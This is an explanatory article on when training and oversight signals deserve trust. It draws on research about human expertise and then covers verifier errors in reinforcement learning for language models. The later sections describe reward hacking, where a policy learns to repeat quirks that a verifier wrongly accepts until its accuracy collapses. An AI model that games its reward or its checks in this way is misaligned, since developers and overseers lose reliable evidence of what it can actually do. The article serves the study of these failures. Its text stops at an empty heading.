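# When AI training and oversight signals can be trusted: the speed and clarity of feedback

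## How people and AI systems learn from outcomes

Feedback is the information a learner gets about how its judgments or actions turned out. A chess player learns within hours whether a plan worked, while a hiring committee may never learn how the candidates it turned away would have done. Psychologists have asked since the 1950s which kinds of experience make people accurate and which only make them confident. The same question now applies to the training and oversight of AI systems. Developers train these systems by scoring their outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. An overseer, a person or another AI system that reviews an AI's work, has to decide whether to accept that work, often on little more than a sense that it looks right.

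A score or a reviewer's hunch is worth trusting only if its source has been corrected after past mistakes. Reviewers earn some trust when they find out that they passed bad work and change what they look for. If they never hear what became of the work they passed, even a thousand reviews give little reason to trust them, however experienced they feel. Similarly, if nobody compares an automatic scorer's verdicts with the truth, its errors persist and affect every system trained on its scores.

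### When experience produces skill

The standard account of when experience works is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. It compares the research traditions in which they had each spent a career. Researchers in Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, study experienced people at work and mostly admire them. In 1986 Klein and two colleagues investigated how fireground commanders choose a course of action under time pressure. The commanders usually came up with one option, rather than weighing two as the researchers had guessed. They recognised the kind of fire they faced, imagined carrying out the first plan that came to mind, and changed the plan only if they imagined it going wrong. Later work found that nurses in neonatal intensive care could pick out infants with life-threatening infections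 before the blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first say how. Interviewers recovered the cues by taking the nurses through specific incidents. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, grew out of failures of human judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman found a similar failure in his own judgment as a young man assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the officer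 school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

The two bodies of evidence don't contradict each other, so the useful question is where experience produces skill. Kahneman and Klein start from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back stored information, which supplies the answer. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment with valid cues and a real chance to learn them, which takes prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

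Validity is a property of the environment, not of the person judging it. An environment has high validity if there are stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between those cues and the results of possible actions. A building about to collapse in a fire very likely gives early signs, even if nobody present can name them. A share about to rise very likely gives no public sign, because buyers would already have acted on it and moved the price. This is a reason to trust a veteran commander's unease about a floor over a veteran trader's enthusiasm for a stock, even before knowing anything else about either person. Validity also limits what people can learn from experience, since prompt results from an unpredictable process are noise, even over twenty years. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter, that experience can supply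 accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable.

An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because the better bet reliably improves a player's prospects, even though it often loses. But uncertainty increases the number of outcomes a learner needs to see. Suppose a player wants to tell a bet that wins 60 percent of the time from a coin toss. Over 100 bets, chance alone typically moves the observed win rate by about 5 percentage points in either direction, so a true edge of 10 points begins to stand out. If the bet wins only 52 percent of the time, it takes about 2,500 bets for the edge to stand out as clearly. The cue is still valid, but a person who makes a few dozen such bets a year would need decades to learn that.

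Kahneman and Klein conclude that high subjective confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which is a problem for anyone who relies on expert reviewers. Correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. People tend to be confident when the information they have is consistent, whatever its quality, so five documents that repeat one rumour can feel like strong evidence. People also often fail to check their intuitions. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive price for the ball is 10 cents, and although simple addition shows that the correct price is 5 cents, between 50% and 90% of students, depending on the university, answer incorrectly. It is safer to assess a judgment by the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning it than by the judge's confidence.

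### Good and poor experts

The idea that the task matters as much as the expert is older than the 2009 paper. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite verdicts on experts because they had studied different work. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists at static ones such as physics. Competence in his theory depends on knowledge of the field, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and a task with suitable characteristics, and he thought the last of these had had too little attention. He sorted occupations by how well experienced members performed:

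| Performance of experienced professionals | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
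| Good at some tasks, poor at others | nurses, physicians, auditors |

The occupations in the first row tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of repetition and good feedback, and to involve judging things that stay the same. A grain inspector can grade a sample and have someone measure it the same day, whereas an admissions officer waits years for results and sees them only for the students who got in.

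The lists draw on studies that judged experts by different standards. Kahneman and Klein note that naturalistic researchers usually compare professionals with the best of their peers, whereas researchers on biases compare them with the best statistical model of the same information, which is a much harder test. A clinician can be more accurate than every novice and still less accurate than a formula. Some of the difference between the first row and the second may therefore come from which researchers did the studies. More direct evidence that the task matters comes from *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), which compared meteorologists' forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The forecasters were highly accurate and mostly agreed with one another, and the differences between the two tasks were much greater than the differences between forecasters.

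The third row of the table describes fractionated expertise, in which a professional is skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others within the same job. Kahneman and Klein believe this is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be reliable on hard data such as accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well how a firm's products will sell but have no skill in judging whether its shares are cheap. The danger is that people gain confidence from ample feedback on one task and carry it over to a task where they lack skill. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that experts may be at greater risk here than beginners. A beginner's weak hunch prompts careful thought, but an expert's hunch about an unfamiliar matter comes as quickly and forcefully as a sound one, so checking feels unnecessary.

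This matters for AI because companies now hire specialists to define what a good answer is. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how the company turns interviews with experts into automated judges of AI output. They suggest that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment may meet the conditions for valid intuition, but Shanteau put intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Fractionation could reconcile the two views if the tasks in question have prompt and clear results, but that would have to be shown for each task. The white paper's validation measured how far experts agreed with each other and how far the automated judge agreed with them, and such agreement can be high even when the experts' conclusions have never been tested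 against outcomes.

Goldfarb and colleagues make the fair point that a field's place in the table need not be permanent. Kahneman and Klein used long-range political forecasting as their example of an environment with practically no validity, because Philip Tetlock had found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock later found that "superforecasters", who combined structured methods with regular calibration, clearly outperformed experts who relied on unstructured judgment. Regular scoring against events provides the kind of feedback that the second condition requires. It is unclear how much of the improvement could extend to forecasts decades ahead, since nobody would get a score in time to use it.

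Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgment, described these differences using the terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, Hogarth (2002) defines a kind environment as one in which people get accurate and timely feedback, and their intuitions become accurate. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in responses that are quite wrong. For example, one physician gained a reputation for predicting typhoid while spreading it with his unwashed hands.

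Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish the setting in which a person learns from the target setting in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match or differ only by random noise. It is wicked if they differ systematically, for instance because the learner never saw the outcomes of some cases or because the population changed without anyone noticing. A very noisy kind environment can allow worse predictions than a mildly wicked one. More observations reduce the effect of noise, but a systematic mismatch can remain however many are collected.

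### How an AI system learns from rewards

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of writing. The model generates text by drawing one token at a time according to these probabilities, so asking it the same question sixteen times will usually produce several different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variety by giving each output a number, called the reward, and adjusting the model's parameters to make outputs like those with higher rewards more likely and outputs like those with lower rewards less likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing outputs. An outcome signal is a reward that depends on the result, regardless of how it was reached.

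The usual way to train a model on questions whose answers a machine can check is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model being trained writes a group of answers. A verifier (the program, test suite, proof checker or model that decides whether an output counts as correct) gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that score above the group average more likely and those below it less likely.

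The comparison step has a simple formula, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name group relative policy optimization. If a group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Earlier methods used a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect on each question. Here the group average provides that estimate with much less computation. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers and the verifier marks 4 of them right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one of the 16, that answer has an advantage of about +3.87. A rare correct answer to a hard question therefore changes the policy a good deal, while a correct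 answer to a question the policy almost always gets right changes it very little.

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the numerator is zero for all of them and the group has no effect on the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group of uniformly wrong answers therefore contributes almost nothing, however many there are. In practice, the procedure also limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer, and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a fixed reference copy of itself.

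*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without human-written examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. At each training step, the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its average accuracy on a single attempt at problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Without being shown how, the model increasingly went back over its own work, and it also wrote longer solutions, because the answers it reached that way were more often right.

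Most of what people want from an AI system has no answer key. For such work, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) outlines the method. People look at pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. Developers fit a separate model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the policy to score highly with the reward model while staying near its starting point. The reward in RLHF is a prediction of what a person would approve of, whereas in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it is the result of a check. RLHF can train a policy on as many attempts as RLVR can, because the reward model can score any number of outputs. But people supplied only the original comparisons, and they may have had no way to find out which of the two outputs was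 better.

Neither kind of reward directly specifies how confident a system should be. The standard for that is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often claims turn out to be true. For example, 70 percent of the claims a calibrated forecaster makes at 70 percent confidence come true. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. An overseer still needs an AI to be calibrated in order to decide which of its claims to check, and calibration can be measured only where claims can eventually be compared with outcomes.

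### What carries over from people to machines

People and AI systems learn most similarly in simple pattern recognition. Researchers in the 1970s estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. *Bongard* (2026) compares this sort of expertise with that of neural networks trained on chess positions, which can play at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and both people and AI systems learn it well. Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply to both. Training cannot extract a regularity that the data do not contain, and a learner that is told its wrong answers are correct will learn wrong answers.

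Hogarth's distinction between learning and target settings also applies to AI. A policy may train on problems with answer keys and then work on problems without them, and those two settings may not match. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) was an early paper to apply the kind and wicked labels to AI agents, and it concluded that language models have no way to navigate wicked environments. That conclusion is too strong. In the paper's own example, a customer abruptly leaves a shopping assistant after getting some recommendations, perhaps because they were dissatisfied or distracted. A human shop assistant would not know which either, because the signal is ambiguous for any learner.

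AI systems can practice far more than people can. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours to become skilled, while DeepSeek generated 5.3 million practice answers in a single training run in early 2025. A learner with that much data can use cues too weak for a person to notice. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mainly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the human judges did better in 8. The formulas were often wrong, but less often than the people, because they used weak regularities and applied them consistently, which people do not manage to do. Low validity therefore limits a machine's accuracy, but a machine can still learn more under those conditions than an unaided expert can.

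People learn far more from each case than AI systems do. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, and a fire commander learns from fires that colleagues describe and from imagined ones. In RLVR, an answer may run to tens of thousands of tokens and receive only a 1 or 0, which doesn't show which step went wrong. If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, the policy learns nothing, as the formula shows, whereas a student would at least learn that the approach was hopeless.

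The largest difference is that training searches for whatever earns reward, including errors in the signal. Gupta and Joshi observe that the group-relative method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives, which are wrong outputs marked right. If one of the 4 accepted answers in the earlier group of 16 is wrong but was accepted because of a quirk in its format, it gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the three correct answers. The update makes the quirk slightly more common, so it appears more often in later groups and earns more reward. If the quirk works on hard problems where genuine attempts mostly fail, it will soon earn more reward than anything else the policy does. People also game the measures applied to them, but a trainee radiologist does not usually try millions of ways to be marked correct, and most trainees would recognise a fluke in the marking,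 whereas the reward a policy receives does not distinguish a fluke from a correct answer.

DeepSeek's engineers designed their training to limit this risk. They used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models' errors in large runs, which is known as reward hacking. They used preference rewards for the later, general-purpose model, but according to *DeepSeek-R1* only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to hacking. A human learner's environment is kind or wicked more or less from the start, but a policy's can begin kind, with a few scattered errors that look like noise, and become wicked as the policy learns to exploit the errors that repeat. Gupta and Joshi make much the same distinction as Hogarth and colleagues: a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

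Human overseers learn the outcomes of too few cases. A reviewer who judged 20 pieces of AI work each working day and eventually found out the truth about one in ten would learn about 500 outcomes a year, which is more than many jobs would provide. At that rate, it would take more than ten thousand years to match the feedback in DeepSeek's run. By the arithmetic of the poker example, 500 outcomes are enough to notice that a warning sign goes with bad work 60 percent of the time instead of 50. Noticing one at 52 percent would take five years, and by then the AI the reviewer had learned to review would be long out of use. An AI overseer can train on far more cases, but its training signal needs the same scrutiny as the policy's.

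How much a person or an AI system can learn from a signal depends on four of the signal's properties. Accuracy is how often the signal agrees with the truth. Exploitability is whether the learner can produce the signal's errors on purpose. Delay is the time between making a decision and learning its outcome. A long delay means fewer lessons and makes it harder to tell which decision was responsible. Confounding is how much the outcome reflects things other than the quality of the judgment, including the effects of the judge's own actions. A signal can be good on some of these properties and bad on others. A test suite that runs in seconds and errs once in a thousand programs may have a loophole that a policy will find within days. The ten-year survival rate of a surgeon's patients is very hard to fake, but it comes far too late to use for training.

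## Random mistakes in checking answers

Besides false positives, a verifier can produce false negatives, marking right answers wrong. Most training runs contain both, and neither necessarily ruins the result. A policy learns from many verdicts, so random mistakes partly cancel out. How much the mistakes cancel out depends on how often the verifier errs, in which direction, and whether its mistakes are random.

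### Which way verifiers err

Programs that check mathematics answers by rule mostly err by rejecting correct ones. They extract the final answer, standardise its notation and compare it with an answer key, but a simple checker may not recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Gupta and Joshi compiled measurements of these errors. At least 99 percent of the mathematics answers that such checkers accept are correct, but on average the checkers accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers, and only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct. Settings also make a large difference. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key.

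Code tests mostly err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so it passes any program whose bugs those inputs don't trigger. When researchers gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9 percent. The original tests for MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3 percent of the model-written programs that a longer suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer suite had also rejected correct programs.

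The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug-fixing tasks from open-source software, also accept some wrong patches. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5 percent when it could keep trying. These figures are the shares of tasks for which a deliberate search can find such a patch. The share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much lower, and the figures don't measure how many good patches the tests reject. Adding tests to fix the problem can introduce new errors. When language models wrote the extra tests, 61.9 percent were defective and rejected the reference solution.

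Language models acting as verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which in one test accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones.

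A single error rate can also hide a lot of variation. One model verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 49 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model writing the answers got stronger. That result comes from outside reinforcement learning, but training is meant to make the policy stronger, so a verifier that tested well beforehand may do worse by the end.

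### What random errors do to learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how errors like these affect group-relative training. They assume that errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. Let *a* be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is Youden's index:

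J = a − b

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A coin toss has J = 0 because it accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A verifier with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The error rates above give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker on MATH-500, about 0.50 for the model verifier, and about 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM.

To see what J does in training, let *c* be the share of the policy's answers that are right. The average reward is q = ca + (1 − c)b, which simplifies to b + cJ. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). An answer's advantage is its reward minus q, divided by σ, so in a large group the averages are

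right answers: (a − q) ÷ σ = (1 − c)J ÷ σ

wrong answers: (b − q) ÷ σ = −cJ ÷ σ

The gap between them is J ÷ σ. Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines which way training goes. If J is positive, right answers become more likely on average and wrong ones less likely. If J is zero, the average update has no direction and the policy only drifts. If J is negative, training makes the policy worse, and does so faster with more computing power.

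A verifier that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has J = 0.7. If half of the policy's answers are right, q is 0.55 and σ is just under 0.5, so the gap is about 1.41. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2, so learning with this one runs about 70 percent as fast.

Now suppose that the questions are hard and only 5 percent of answers are right. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 81 percent of the answers it rewards are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction, because the verifier also rejects 760 wrong answers, and those rejections slightly outweigh the 190 mistaken rewards. The average advantage is about −0.08 for a wrong answer and +1.57 for a right one. Training is slower, however, at about 36 percent of the speed that a perfect verifier would allow.

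Rad and colleagues summarise the slowdown as proportional to J, which is a good approximation when about half the answers are right. On hard questions, the kind of error also matters. If a verifier with J = 0.7 makes only false negatives, the 5-percent policy learns at about 83 percent of full speed. If it makes only false positives, the policy learns at about 32 percent of full speed, because there are so many wrong answers to accept by mistake. On questions that the policy nearly always gets right, false negatives slow learning more. A developer training a model on problems at the edge of its ability should therefore worry more about false positives, even when two verifiers have the same J.

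The full analysis gives an equation for p, the share of wrong answers, as training proceeds:

dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. As long as J is positive, p keeps falling towards zero, so errors change how long learning takes but not its final result. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". There are two exceptions. If p is exactly 1, the policy never produces a right answer, so even a perfect verifier has nothing to reinforce. The other exception occurs when developers penalise drift from the reference copy. Training then stops where the penalty balances the reward's effect, which is weaker when J is smaller, so noise lowers the final accuracy and longer training cannot recover it.

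### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on about 10,000 Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model made by Alibaba. They flipped the test suite's verdicts at chosen rates, used no drift penalty, and ran each main setting five times for 1,410 training steps. The untrained model solved 12.8 percent of 594 held-out problems.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Held-out problems solved |
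|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. At the same J, false positives do more harm than false negatives, as expected when a policy starts out mostly wrong. The verifier from the worked example produced nearly three quarters of the gain from a perfect one. But the experiments were too short to show whether runs with noisy verifiers would eventually catch up, so they support the claim about the speed of learning better than the claim about its endpoint.

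Other experiments found even more tolerance of wrong rewards. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. With half the rewards flipped, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, fit the theory less well because it collapsed when only 30 percent of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The formula describes the average update, but real training uses small groups whose results scatter around that average. A possible but unestablished explanation is that this scatter pushes some policies in the wrong direction before the average has its effect.

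Part of the tolerance comes from how the experimenters add the errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares flipping the verdicts on a whole group of answers with flipping them one answer at a time. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 10 percent of groups, they cancel the signal from another 10 percent, which leaves 80 percent of the original signal. Separate flips do more damage when right answers are rare. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is right. With clean rewards it has an advantage of +3.87, as in the earlier example. If the verifier also accepts two wrong answers, all three get +2.08, so two thirds of the positive advantage goes to wrong answers.

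Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP programming problems with some of the verdicts on its programs flipped. In whole-group flips, every verdict in a group of answers to the same problem was reversed. At rates up to 20 percent, these flips left the model's average score late in training within 1 point of the clean result, and at 30 percent it lost 2 points. With 10 percent of programs flipped individually, its best score was 86.4 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for whole-group flips at the same rate and 90.0 percent for clean training. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 90 validation problems and some settings had only one or two runs. For whole-group flips at 20 percent, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The paper's title is fair for the errors it tested, but a real verifier seldom reverses its verdict on every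 answer to a question at once.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. In their experiments, also reported by Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The training had a fixed length and a drift penalty, and both can turn slower learning into a lower final score. It also left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the policy, and restoring it recovered about 6 points. The results make the theory less reassuring for developers without refuting it, because every real training run has a budget and few developers can wait for a noisy run to catch up.

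### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Unlike a random flip, an error in the answer key recurs every time the question comes up. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30 percent. If the key lists the popular wrong answer as correct, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts four in seven of the wrong ones. J for that question is about −0.57, so further practice makes the policy worse at it. If only one question in ten has such an error, the verifier's average J still looks good. In Hogarth's terms, a wrong key makes part of the environment wicked, whereas random flips only add noise to a kind one.

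The damage from a wrong answer in the key depends on whether the policy already tends to give that answer. If it never does, every attempt scores zero and the group of attempts has no effect on training. A label taken from the policy's own errors is the worst case in this respect, because the policy gives that answer often and is rewarded each time.

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started with supposedly wrong labels that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated for *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). When they checked 20 of the labels, 8 were right, either because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. A fuller check with GPT-5 models and manual inspection removed 16.4 percent of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong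 labels. Across three sets of mathematics benchmarks, training on these labels gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. Even when only 10 percent of the labels were wrong, scores were 1.5 points lower on average.

The policy's rewards did not reveal the problem. They averaged 149 percent higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, because the policy easily repeated mistakes it already made. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The policy's answers also became shorter and less varied. With several attempts at each problem, its success rate was up to 6 points lower than before training.

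A similar loss appeared with errors that people had made. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and found and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Five models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected versions.

It is harder to say how much worse labels from the model's own errors are than random flips at the same rate. When half the rewards are flipped at random, the model has nothing to learn from, but when half the labels are wrong, it can still learn from the other half. In Zhu and Kang's tests, several training methods lost between 3 and 7 points at that rate. Random whole numbers were more harmful as labels than the model's own errors. They pushed the policy below its untrained accuracy, probably because answers earned a reward only when they matched by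 luck.

The stronger reason to worry about wrong answer keys is that the usual remedies fail. More training doesn't average out a recurring mistake. Some training methods correct for noise by adjusting rewards according to the verifier's known error rates, which can work well when errors are random. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true error rates for their data, and it didn't consistently improve results. A pair of average rates can't describe a dataset in which J is 1 for some questions and negative for others. The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found to work for wrong reference answers was checking the labels again.

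### Random rewards that raised scores

A reward that depends only on a coin toss has J = 0 and should not improve the model. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, it raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. But when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 percent. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Rewarding any answer that put something in the required box raised it by 13.8 points, and rewarding matches to labels chosen to be wrong raised it by 24.1, though Zhu and Kang later found that many of those labels were right.

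The gains mostly did not appear in Llama models or in OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They were also small on the 2025 AIME, whose problems came out after the models' training data was collected. On that test, the rewards that carried little or no information changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Shao and colleagues favour clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability, as the explanation for the gains from random rewards. With a typical limit of 20 percent, one update can raise a token's probability from 50 to 60 percent, but a rarer token's only from 1 to 1.2 percent. Random rewards push equally in all directions, and the limit then tilts the result towards what the model already tends to do. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers. It couldn't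 run the code, but it was much more accurate when it wrote some. Random rewards eventually raised that share above 90 percent. Without clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably. Even without any training, making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its score by 15 points. A good part of the gain from random rewards could therefore come from a habit the model already had.

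A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but did little for Llama or harmed it. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Some of the apparent improvement may also be recovery from a poor prompt, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply reduced the untrained model's accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reported gains, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained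 one with a good prompt.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that neither account is a complete explanation. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to act as a useful signal, and they report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination in one model family would not explain. They think the model's strength matters most, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers and so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

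More recent evidence suggests that a model's original training matters too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of an OLMo model from different stages of that training and trained both on the same two sets of answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained an average of 13.7 points with one set and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6. The number of wrong answers rewarded was the same for both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. Memorised benchmark answers are an unlikely cause because the test problems were synthetic. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but does not yet use reliably.

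Their most dramatic figures should be read with some care. In one run, the later version went from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the average gain across the 16 runs in that setting was only 4.5 points. Random rewards send each run in a different direction, and someone has to mark the answers correctly to find out which run went well. Choosing the best run therefore uses some of the information that the rewards left out.

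The dispute remains open, and more than one of the explanations may be partly right. Under any of them, a higher benchmark score after training does not prove that the verifier was accurate, that its rewards taught the policy anything, or that the policy gained a new ability. This is a problem for much of the research on verifier errors, since Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. A control run with coin-toss rewards helps to show how much of the improvement depends on informative rewards. Rad and colleagues included such a run, and Lv and colleagues in effect did too when they flipped half the rewards. In both cases the policy learned little or nothing from the coin-toss rewards and a good deal from noisy but informative ones, so their evidence that training can work despite random errors still holds.

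## Checking errors that a model learns to exploit

A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand can do more harm than one that accepts half of all wrong answers at random, if it accepts every wrong answer containing some quirk that the policy can learn to repeat. Training then makes the quirk more common, and the verifier's error rate rises.

### How a rare error grows

At the start of training, the reinforcement a quirk receives is roughly the share of answers that contain it multiplied by the average advantage of those answers. Suppose a verifier accepts any answer with a certain quirk, and the policy produces the quirk once in 1,000 answers. DeepSeek's run scored 512 answers at each step, so the quirk would appear about every other step. An answer with the quirk gets an advantage of +3.87 if the other 15 answers in its group all fail, but only +0.26 if 14 of them are right. The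 same error is therefore reinforced fifteen times as strongly on questions the policy can't yet answer as on those it usually gets right.

If every step made the quirk 5 percent more common, compounding would take it from one answer in 1,000 to half of all answers in about 130 steps. But a quirk that the policy produces once in a billion answers would almost certainly never appear among DeepSeek's 5.3 million, however much reward it would have earned. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compared training runs that began with different levels of exploits. When the starting level was 0.5, the verifier accepted more answers over time while fewer were correct. When it was 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose for as long as the experiment recorded them.

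The index J sets the direction of learning when errors are random, but it can't be used to predict this failure. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, plus the 2 percent of wrong answers that contain a certain word. Its J is 0.98. As the model uses the word in more of its wrong answers, J falls towards zero, but it can't become negative because the verifier never rejects a right answer. The theory for random errors would therefore predict slower learning, or at worst none, yet accuracy can fall to almost zero.

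### Experiments with planted errors

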